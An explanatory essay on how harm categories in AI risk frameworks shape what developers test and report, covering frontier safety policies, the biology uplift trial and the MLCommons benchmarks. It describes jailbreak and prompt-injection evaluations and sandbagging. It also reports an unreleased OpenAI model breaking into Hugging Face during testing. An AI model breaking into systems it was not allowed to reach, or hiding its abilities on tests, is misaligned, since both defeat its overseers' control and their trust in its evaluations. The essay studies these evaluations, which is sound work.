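# How harm categories in AI risk frameworks shape what developers measure

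## Risk frameworks, their harm categories and the documents that report test results

AI risk frameworks are laws, standards and company policies that list the ways an AI system could cause harm and set out how the people who build or use it should assess and manage those harms. The lists vary widely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four entries, all of them ways AI could cause a catastrophe. The Generative AI Profile, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024, has twelve, ranging from help with weapons to the environmental impact of computing.

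Developers test their models before release and publish some of the results. The harm categories in risk frameworks are one influence on which tests they run. It is hard to say how strong that influence is, partly because developers also add and drop tests for unrelated reasons.

### Categories, tests and cards

A harm category is a named kind of harm or dangerous capability listed in a risk framework. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide which models need extra safeguards. One of the framework's categories, Cybersecurity, covers a model's ability to help attack and defend computer systems.

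A harm taxonomy is a set of defined harm categories, some of which may be divided into subcategories. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws. The document contains a small taxonomy with four categories: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. The definitions can be quite specific. Loss of control, for example, includes failures to direct, modify or shut down a model, as well as autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

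(The word "category" has another sense, which can mislead. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the general document that the Generative AI Profile supplements, divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage, and then divides the functions into "categories". Those are groups of actions for an organisation to take. They aren't harms.)

Frontier safety policies are companies' own rules for severe risks from their most capable models. They usually set capability thresholds for a harm category, which describe the levels of ability at which extra safeguards become necessary. OpenAI's biological and chemical category has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 could. It reaches Critical when it can enable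 an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat without a human. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

OpenAI sets thresholds only for its Tracked Categories. It keeps a second list, Research Categories, for areas where it is still working out the threat or how to measure it, such as sandbagging (when a model deliberately underperforms on a test). The equivalent terms in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels, for severe risk, and Tracked Capability Levels, for significant risk that may arise at lower ability.

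An evaluation is any test of a model's capability, its behaviour or the safeguards around it. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed, reusable set of test items and a scoring rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its own refusals. One is a benchmark, for which OpenAI assembled a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity and counted the share that the model refused. In the other, automated attackers talked with the model over several turns and changed their strategy in response to its answers. The model passed at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the *n*.

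The attackers' questions in that second test depend on the model's answers, so it is an evaluation but not a benchmark. It is also far harder to pass. A model that resisted each attempt with probability 0.99 would resist all of 100 independent attempts only about 37% of the time. Two scores both reported as "jailbreaks" can therefore mean very different things.

Results like these reach the public mostly through model cards and system cards. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, first posted in 2018 and presented at a conference in 2019. The paper describes a short document that accompanies a trained model and gives its intended uses and its measured performance under different conditions, including across demographic groups.

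A system card covers the safeguards and product around a model as well as the model itself. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises from how data, model and product interact. But a document's name doesn't reliably indicate what it contains. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their models, Google mostly publishes model cards, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose. Meta's library of 22 system cards largely explains how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. Sidhpurwala and colleagues object to this lack of a standard format because it confuses the organisations that adopt AI systems. It also makes it harder to count which categories each company reports on.

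### Guidance, law and company policy

Frameworks differ widely in how binding they are. NIST's is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size and in any sector. NIST (2023) recommends using human judgement to choose both the specific metrics and their threshold values, which an organisation could do without ever publishing a score.

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. A voluntary Code of Practice describes in detail how developers can meet those duties.

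A frontier safety policy is a promise that a company makes about its own conduct, and the company can change it. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary, and separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun rewriting its policy after concluding that its then-unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

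These kinds of force overlap in practice, because a law can lead a company to write a second list. OpenAI now has two, with very different thresholds for severe harm. The *Preparedness Framework* defines harm as severe when thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or when economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy the EU Code and a California law, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The financial thresholds differ by at least a hundredfold, though the two frameworks cover much the same subject matter. Anthropic likewise uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. "The company's list" can therefore be ambiguous, and a test that seems to be run under a voluntary policy may be run to comply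 with a statute.

### What the lists sort

The lists also categorize different kinds of things. NIST's general framework lists qualities a system should have, such as being safe, privacy-enhanced, and fair with harmful bias managed, while the Generative AI Profile mostly lists harms to people and society. OpenAI's Tracked Categories are capabilities, and each definition begins with an AI's "ability". Google first separates danger from people misusing the model from danger that comes from misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) and the model's skill at machine learning research.

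Anthropic's entry "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" fits none of these descriptions very well. It depends on a model's capacity for autonomy and subterfuge, but also on how heavily people rely on the model and how much access they give it to sensitive assets. The same model could cross that threshold because its owner deployed it differently, and tests of the model alone would not detect the change.

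A good part of the Astra card concerns behaviours, or how the model responds to requests, under headings such as self-harm and sexual content. Testers assess a capability by measuring what the model *can* do, often with safeguards switched off, and a behaviour by measuring what it *does* when a user asks. Harms to society are harder to test because they happen after release, if at all, so testers have to use a proxy, a measurable task that stands in for the harm.

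Google and OpenAI classify the risk that someone will use a chatbot to sway an election differently. Google puts it under Harmful Manipulation, a type of misuse with its own Critical Capability Level (which Google labels exploratory), so it is part of the capability assessment before a new frontier model's first release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no such category. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* instead assigns persuasion to the Model Spec (OpenAI's guide to how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI does include harmful manipulation in the list it wrote for regulators, but argues there that monitoring after release suits many of the listed risks better than evaluations beforehand.

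None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers election influence. Its policy mentions manipulation, but only in the sense of a misaligned model manipulating its own users. The nearest heading in NIST's Profile is information integrity. A reader who looked only for a category called "persuasion" would miss these references. Of the three companies' documents, only Google's makes this concern a regular subject of assessment before release.

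### The main categories in December 2026

| Framework | Force | Main categories |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, Generative AI Profile (2024) | Voluntary guidance | CBRN information or capabilities; confabulation (confident false output); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias or homogenisation; human–AI configuration; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene, degrading or abusive content; value chain and component integration |
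| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Supports binding law | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Company policy | Tracked: biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Research: long-range autonomy; sandbagging; autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Company policy | Misuse: CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation. Also: machine learning R&D and misalignment |
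| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Company policy | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons; novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated R&D in key domains |

Two of these rows may become outdated, because OpenAI is rewriting its framework and NIST is revising its general one. OpenAI was still applying its existing thresholds in September 2026, when it announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

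Every row includes biological and chemical weapons, and every row except Anthropic's includes cybersecurity. The number of entries is a poor measure of a framework's breadth, because Anthropic has two categories for chemical and biological weapons, while Google has one that also covers nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological threats on its research list.

Privacy, bias and intellectual property appear only in NIST's row, but the companies may still test for them, since all three describe their frontier policies as one part of a larger safety effort. In the Astra card, for example, OpenAI reports tests for users under 18 in six areas, including eating disorders and emotional reliance. None of the six is a category in the *Preparedness Framework*. The tests follow from OpenAI's Model Spec and its safety policies for teenagers, so published scores can originate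 outside a frontier framework.

### Measuring, reporting and the question about change

A developer measures by running tests, but outsiders can normally see only what it reports publicly. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, the framework has almost nothing about the actual evaluations, and readers have to go to the system cards for them.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which are organised by threat rather than by model. Its *Risk Report* (2026) presents a long argument about misalignment as a series of numbered claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company's policy allows it to redact sensitive details from these reports. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

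For some categories, the gap between what developers measure and what they report is probably permanent. OpenAI observes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so a thorough nuclear evaluation, if one exists, is unlikely to appear in a system card. When a system card reports no result for a category, the developer may have run no test, withheld the result, or published it under another heading.

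OpenAI misconfigured its original runs of Astra on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, and corrected the scores nineteen days after publication. It also warns against comparing most scores across its cards, because the policies, graders and datasets behind them keep changing.

With those limits, the question is whether published tests change when a category changes, in which direction, and after how long. A category may be added, renamed, split, merged or removed. When a category is added, a developer might run new tests or just relabel tests it had already published. After a removal, it might stop the tests or continue them under another heading. One rough measure is coverage, the share of a taxonomy's categories for which a developer reports at least one result. The delay runs from the date of the new framework text to the first card that reflects it.

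Tests sometimes come before the harm category. OpenAI sets five conditions for a Tracked Category, one of which is that OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm. A danger that nobody yet knows how to measure therefore can't become a Tracked Category, however serious it is.

Timing alone can't show that a change in harm categories caused a change in testing. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) from the Astra card because recent models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. If OpenAI had also removed a related harm category that month, the two changes would have looked connected.

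## How a named harm becomes a reported score

A category such as biological weapons is too broad to test directly. Before a company can report a number for it in a system card, it has to describe who might do the harm and how, and decide how capable a model would need to be to raise the risk. It then has to find tasks that stand in for that capability, choose a result that should cause concern, run the tests, interpret the scores and decide what to publish. Each decision can leave something out, so two companies can start from the same category and report very different things.

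Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers most of these steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more specific about who makes the decisions.

### From category to threshold

Google's staff choose the categories. Google says they draw on internal risk taxonomies, in-house expertise and outside research, and continue to look for new risk domains. Google's other safety work may still address a risk outside the current four domains, but that risk has no critical level, so no test result for it can trigger the framework's safeguards.

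The next step is a threat model, which describes who would do the harm, with what resources and by what route. Google writes specific scenarios for each domain. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. The tests can only cover routes that somebody thought of and considered worth testing.

The company then sets a threshold. Google traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines a Critical Capability Level as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. In the CBRN domain, a model reaches that level when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google doesn't quantify "severe", while OpenAI does. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's threshold for helping novices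 could mean enabling 0.01% of them or all of them. This ambiguity affects test design, because rare successes would show up only in a very large group of people.

Some thresholds depend on how a model has been used, which a test of the model can't show. A model reaches Google's first critical level for machine learning research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates. Google therefore allows itself to use information about its own research progress as well as evaluations. It argues that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort than Google into using its models this way, which isn't true of weapons or hacking.

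### Proxy tasks and alert thresholds

Google calls its tests for dangerous capabilities "early warning evaluations". They target the scenarios in the threat model and estimate how close a model is to a critical or tracked level. Testers try to give the model the extra computing time and supporting software (known as scaffolding) that users are likely to add later, since a bare model could look weaker than it is. The procedure works like this:

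1. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, mainly with early warning evaluations. It may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.
2. Google compares the evidence with an alert threshold, which it sets slightly below the critical level.
3. If the model reaches the alert threshold, staff analyse how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts as needed, and prepare a response plan.
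4. The plan usually applies safeguards. If staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead.
5. For later versions of the model, Google first looks for a material change in capability, using evidence such as size and general benchmark scores. It repeats the full assessment only if the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

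Alert thresholds are necessary because a model could pass a critical level between two assessments. Suppose a score of 80 on some test meant a model had reached the critical level, and scores rose by about 10 points from one assessment to the next. An alert at 70 would give just enough warning. With an alert at 78, a model could score 77, trigger no alert, and pass 80 before anyone tested it again. If progress sped up, even an alert at 70 could come too late, and Google says it may then lower the threshold or test more often.

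It is hard to know whether 80 is the right threshold, because a critical level describes how a model affects what people can do in the world, while a test score counts correct answers or completed tasks. Someone has to decide which score corresponds to which effect. Google allows expert assessments to inform its alert thresholds, but its framework doesn't give the threshold values. Moving a threshold is reasonable if the first one was too cautious, but outsiders can't check whether it was.

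OpenAI runs automated tests called "scalable evaluations" and sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance. It can follow them with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, and treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities because better techniques may later reveal more. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a safety test needs to give an upper bound. That would require a margin for what better techniques might reveal, and OpenAI mentions none.

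A proxy can also cover only part of its category. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole "Biological and Chemical" category, on the grounds that biological threats could be more severe. A card could therefore report a result for that category with little or no testing on chemistry.

### Scores, judgements and publication

Most tests produce several results, and someone has to decide how to combine them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the AI auditing company Eticas, uses published results on whether an early version of GPT-4 would reveal email addresses from earlier in its context. The model revealed none when testers just asked, 51% after one example of a model disclosing an address, and 84% after three. The mean is 45%, which describes none of the three conditions, and a developer that ran only the first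 test could report a perfect score. Eticas grades on the worst result, so it gives the model an E, its lowest grade.

People then interpret the scores. OpenAI's staff compile the automated results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. It uses what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", so passing an indicative threshold doesn't determine its finding. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. At Google, "the appropriate governance function", which the company doesn't name, decides whether to release a model that has reached one of the company's levels. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

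OpenAI's assessment of its Astra model shows how a finding can change with further evaluation while the threshold stays the same. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical capability, based on recent tests and expert assessments. After more evaluations, it reported a firm finding in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. Constantin reported that the weaker finding had already been enough for OpenAI to pause work on the model.

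Developers can also be too complacent in their judgements. Another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

The last decision is what to publish. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to release the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations for each Tracked Category and its reasons for deploying the model, though it may redact or summarise them. For Research Categories, it commits only to sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. Google's framework doesn't commit to publishing scores, so the results in its model cards go beyond what the framework requires. Google does aim to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated,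 material risk to public safety.

### Biological risk: from novice uplift to a laboratory trial

Biological risk illustrates the whole process well because researchers have tested it in several ways. The usual threat model is "novice uplift", in which an AI model helps someone with little training do what would otherwise take an expert. OpenAI's High threshold for biology follows this threat model.

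The easiest proxy to run is a knowledge test, in which testers ask the model questions about biology and laboratory procedure and count the correct answers. Experts in the field developed OpenAI's tests, which cover the information someone would need at each stage of creating a threat, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. Frontier models already outperform experts on several public benchmarks of this kind. But these tests don't measure what a novice can do with the model's help, which is what the threat model is about.

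Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the second question directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

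For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked independently on five laboratory tasks that together model a procedure with both legitimate and dangerous uses. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The researchers decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing the three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

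Very few people in either group succeeded, and far fewer than anyone had expected:

| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (P = 0.76), but only nine people finished, which is too few to rule out an effect from AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

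The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including a core task completed by 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an analysis designed after seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in the likelihood of success to more than a doubling of it.

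Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why models that beat experts on benchmarks helped novices so little. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The participants may also have used the models badly. For example, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more did no better on the one task with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

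The trial is closer to the real danger than a knowledge test, but it is still a proxy. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project, so the full task would be harder. But a determined attacker might be more skilled or persistent than these volunteers, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

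OpenAI's High threshold requires "meaningful" assistance to novices, but nothing in the framework indicates whether 1.4 times is meaningful. Better measurement couldn't resolve that, even if it showed that 1.4 was exactly right, because the question is where the threshold lies.

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach apply the social science concept of construct validity to computer systems. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it claims to measure. They start from the fact that nobody can directly observe properties such as a person's creditworthiness or risk of reoffending. People have to infer these "constructs" from things they can observe, using assumptions that may be wrong.

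Jacobs and Wallach break this down into several questions, two of which apply well to the biology example. Content validity is whether a measure covers all the relevant parts of the construct. A written test of novice uplift has poor content validity because it doesn't measure practical skill or involve a novice. Convergent validity is whether different measures of the same construct agree. The benchmarks and the trial seem to disagree, though the trial was too small to be sure. A test can lack both kinds of validity and still be highly reliable, meaning that it gives the same score every time.

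### When measurability decides the category

So far the category has come first and the test second. The influence also runs the other way, most explicitly in OpenAI's rules for Tracked Categories. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
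- **Severe:** a plausible threat model reaches OpenAI's bar for severe harm (thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars).
- **Net new:** people could not already cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

Some of the Research Categories are off the main list because they don't meet the requirement that a risk be "measurable". Others are off it because they don't cause harm directly but could weaken the safeguards against something else. Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, is especially hard to measure because a model that was very good at it might also hide that ability. The model's low scores in the Tracked Categories would then mean very little. OpenAI plans to find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging, or else to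 assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability.

The severity bar excludes many more harms, including some that are fairly easy to measure. Biased hiring decisions, leaks of personal data, emotional dependence on a chatbot and a billion-dollar wave of fraud would rarely approach that level of severity. The fifth criterion also rules out harms that build up slowly and can be reversed. Persuasion failed the criteria too, although OpenAI had already been testing for it and rated recent models "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

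There is a good argument for requiring measurability. A threshold is a commitment to act when a model reaches a certain point. If nobody can tell whether it has, the company's engineers don't know when to act, and critics can't show that the company broke its word. OpenAI says it wants thresholds "we can measure", and defends the high severity bar as a way to give the worst risks the attention they deserve.

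The main objection to OpenAI's rule is that measurability depends partly on which tests people have paid to develop. A company that never invests in a test for some danger has a reason to leave that danger off its main list. The danger then gets less regular testing and no promise of published results, which reduces the pressure to develop a test. OpenAI commits to funding measurement research in its Research Categories and to reviewing them periodically, but it sets no deadlines.

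Google's framework suggests that a developer can add a category before it has settled tests for it. The framework includes an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, even though Google calls the research "nascent". A model reaches another level, for stealth and situational awareness, when its abilities are such that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Doubt about what a model can do therefore counts in favour of precautions. These thresholds are looser than OpenAI would accept, but they still create duties. The argument for measurability is thus a strong reason to develop tests, but a weaker reason to wait for them before adding a category.

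The idea that categories shape what people notice is much older than AI risk frameworks. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classification systems such as the international list of diseases and a list of nursing tasks. Nurses developed the task list partly so that hospital records would include work that had gone unrecorded. Bowker and Star argue that every classification makes some things visible and others harder to see, and that once forms and routines depend on the categories, people tend to forget that someone chose them.

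A Tracked Category has a similar role at OpenAI, since it comes with a threat model, regular tests and a promise to publish. But OpenAI's tests for teenage users show that a harm can get published scores without being on the frontier list. Bowker and Star's work, which wasn't about AI companies, gives a reason to expect that categories steer measurement, but evidence from the companies is needed to show whether they do.

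### Do most taxonomies stop at the catalogue?

Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that most harm taxonomies have no influence of this kind, because nobody has worked out how to test what is in them. They write that at least 74 AI risk taxonomies exist and that almost all "stop at the catalog". They consider it easy to name a risk but hard to turn it into a test, a measured value, a severity rating and a grade that an auditor can defend.

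This is plausible for general guidance such as NIST's, which leaves the choice of tests and acceptable scores to its users. The figure of 74 is less helpful because it comes from a separate review that collected risks from 74 frameworks, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues don't check each one to see whether it leads to tests. They discuss fewer than 20 in any detail, and acknowledge that two of these go further than the rest. IBM's Risk Atlas comes with software tools, and a taxonomy called AIR 2024 has its own benchmark.

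Their discussion also leaves out the frontier safety policies of OpenAI and Google, which go well beyond listing harms by connecting categories to tests, thresholds and decisions. Those policies cover only a few harms, and the tests themselves appear elsewhere.

Eticas has so far shown only a small part of how it turns a harm into a grade. The paper works through one of the taxonomy's 70 active subcategories, leaks of personal information, using scores from an existing public benchmark. Eticas has tried the full process in only two areas, privacy and bias, and keeps most of its severity thresholds private. It also sells audits, an interest the paper discloses. The taxonomy includes construct validity, but Eticas has not yet developed a test for it.

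Eticas openly lets testing shape its list of harms. It splits a subcategory when assessing it would take two different methods, and merges two when auditors would always test them together. It compared its taxonomy with NIST's twelve generative AI risks and found that the taxonomy covers seven directly and four partially, but doesn't cover intellectual property. Eticas explains this gap partly by saying that an audit of a system can't measure copyright and patent questions. This is close to OpenAI's "measurable" criterion, but Eticas applies it to everyday harms as well as catastrophes.

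In the privacy example, one test can also count towards many categories. Eticas maps leaks of personal information to seven outside frameworks, including NIST's Profile and the EU AI Act, and some of the matches are much looser than others. A single set of results about email addresses could serve as evidence under all seven. A developer using this approach could report wider coverage by adding a few mappings, without running any new tests.

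## Hazard lists that set the questions in a test

Staff at OpenAI and Google make several judgements between naming a harm and reporting a score. The process is much shorter for some benchmarks, whose developers write a list of hazards and then a batch of prompts for each one. The list therefore determines what the test covers, and deleting a hazard also deletes its questions.

Most safety benchmarks start from a fixed list of hazards. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only risks the developers had defined in advance. Only 34% are explicit about what they leave out.

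### Thirteen hazards, seven tests

MLCommons is a consortium of companies and academics, best known for benchmarks of computing speed. In April 2024 it released a trial version of a safety benchmark for chatbots, described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Its working group compared more than 25 existing taxonomies, interviewed 12 experts from civil society and chose 13 hazards. Each hazard had to involve something widely recognised as illegal, or pose an especially high risk to society or to individuals.

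The trial version tested only seven of the 13: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate. Specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content were on the list but had no questions, so giving out private addresses, for example, would not have affected a model's grade. Vidgen and colleagues attribute the omissions to "feasibility constraints".

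The group wrote the questions by combining short fragments with templates. The fragment "make a bomb", for example, could become a request for instructions, a request for encouragement or a statement that the user had once made one. With 725 fragments and 32 templates, this produced 43,090 prompts. Hate had 27,250 of them, or 63%, because some templates repeated the same sentence for many protected groups. Suicide and self-harm had 1,810.

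The boundaries between hazards also affected the questions. The group wanted each prompt to belong to exactly one hazard, so that no failure would count twice. Terrorism came under violent crimes, so the prompts on chemical and biological weapons left it out. Much of the worry about these weapons concerns terrorists, so both categories missed a realistic part of the danger.

### What changed in AILuminate

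The full version, AILuminate 1.0, tests all 12 of its hazards (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). The official set contains 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per hazard, and MLCommons keeps it secret so that developers can't train on it. Developers can first look for problems using a practice set of the same size.

| Hazard | Version 0.5 (2024) | Version 1.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| The seven hazards in the trial | Tested | Tested |
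| Privacy, intellectual property, defamation, sexual content | Named but untested | Tested |
| Specialised advice (financial, health, legal) | Named but untested | Tested |
| Elections | Named but untested | Merged into specialised advice |
| Bias | Not listed | Not listed; pilot study under way |
| Environmental impact | Not listed | Not listed; described as "untestable" |

The number of hazards fell by one, while the number with tests rose from seven to 12. The contents of some categories also changed. The examples of non-violent crime, for instance, now include hacking, whereas the trial version listed theft, fraud and illegal sales but no cybercrime.

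Merging elections into specialised advice changed how the test treats them. The trial version gave election misinformation as an example of a serious risk to society. Under the rules for specialised advice, annotators look for a disclaimer and do not judge accuracy. A chatbot can therefore fail if it gives the correct polling day without a disclaimer, and pass if it gives the wrong day but recommends checking it. Elections also have no separate grade and share 1,000 prompts with finance, health and law. If the four topics have equal shares, elections make up about 2% of the official test.

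When a test's hazard list omits a harm, responses that cause that harm can improve a system's score. AILuminate counts a response as a violation only if it breaks the rules for one of the 12 hazards, so a response that reinforces a gender stereotype but breaks none of those rules counts as safe and slightly improves the score. MLCommons does have a pilot study of bias, which compares responses to pairs of prompts that differ only in gender. To make the problem tractable, its researchers restricted it to stereotypes about men and women attested in the English-speaking United States.

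Galdon Clavell and colleagues offer a partial remedy for omissions. When their taxonomy includes a way for a risk to arise but they have no test for it, they show the missing test as an empty slot. This would have made the six untested hazards in the trial version obvious on any results page. It would not have revealed the omission of bias, which wasn't on the list.

### How the score weights the list

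The two MLCommons versions combine results differently. In the trial version, a model's overall grade was its lowest grade on any hazard, so the large number of hate prompts gave hate no extra weight. AILuminate pools all the responses and calculates the percentage that are violations. Since every hazard has 1,000 prompts, each counts for one twelfth of the result.

AILuminate then divides that percentage by the score of a reference system, based on the best-performing small models with openly available weights. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", and a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good". ("Excellent" requires no more than 0.1% violations, whatever the reference does.)

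The following example, with invented results, shows what happens when a developer removes a hazard from a test. A chatbot gives 10 bad responses per 1,000 prompts on each of eleven hazards and 130 on the twelfth. The reference system gives 20 on every hazard. The developer then removes the twelfth hazard.

| Invented example | All 12 hazards | Twelfth hazard removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's violations | 240 of 12,000 (2.0%) | 110 of 11,000 (1.0%) |
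| Reference system's violations | 240 of 12,000 (2.0%) | 220 of 11,000 (2.0%) |
| Ratio | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Grade by AILuminate's method | Good | Very Good |
| Grade by the trial version's method | High risk | Moderate-low risk |

The chatbot's violation rate has halved even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The trial version's method is even more sensitive to the deletion, because the worst hazard had determined the whole grade. That method is good at exposing a chatbot's weakness on a listed hazard, but it can't do so if someone removes that hazard from the list.

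More generally, removing a hazard with a score of *x* from *n* equally weighted hazards with an average score of *m* changes the average by (*m* − *x*)/(*n* − 1). Here that is (2 − 13)/11, or minus one percentage point. With 314 hazards instead of 12, the same deletion would lower the average by only about 0.04 percentage points. Readers wouldn't notice that change in the headline score, so they would have to compare the lists to find the deletion.

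There can be good reasons to leave a hazard out of a test. MLCommons treats sexual content and specialised advice as "contextual" hazards, which may be harmless in some products, and lets people who apply its standard omit them. Two scores are then comparable only if both tests include the same hazards.

Equal weights are a choice too, and they don't reflect how often people ask for each kind of content. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of prompts that a model fails to refuse by the prevalence of such requests in real conversations. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, with prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below follows their formula:

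| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per million queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | about 9,000 |

(Yu and colleagues print about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which don't match their own formula. The corrected figures reverse the order of the two.)

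The refusal rates all look fairly high, but the estimated exposure differs by a factor of about 800. The estimate is rough because real requests may be easier or harder to refuse than the benchmark's. It also leaves out severity. Requests for help with a biological weapon are presumably rare, so weighting by frequency alone would make them almost irrelevant. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

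### Llama Guard and the list inside the judge

Someone also has to decide which responses are violations, and when there are tens of thousands of responses, the judge is usually another model. For the trial version, MLCommons used Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta built on its Llama 2 language model to flag unsafe text. Llama Guard had its own set of labels, such as "Criminal Planning", so the responses were marked using a different list from the one used to write the questions.

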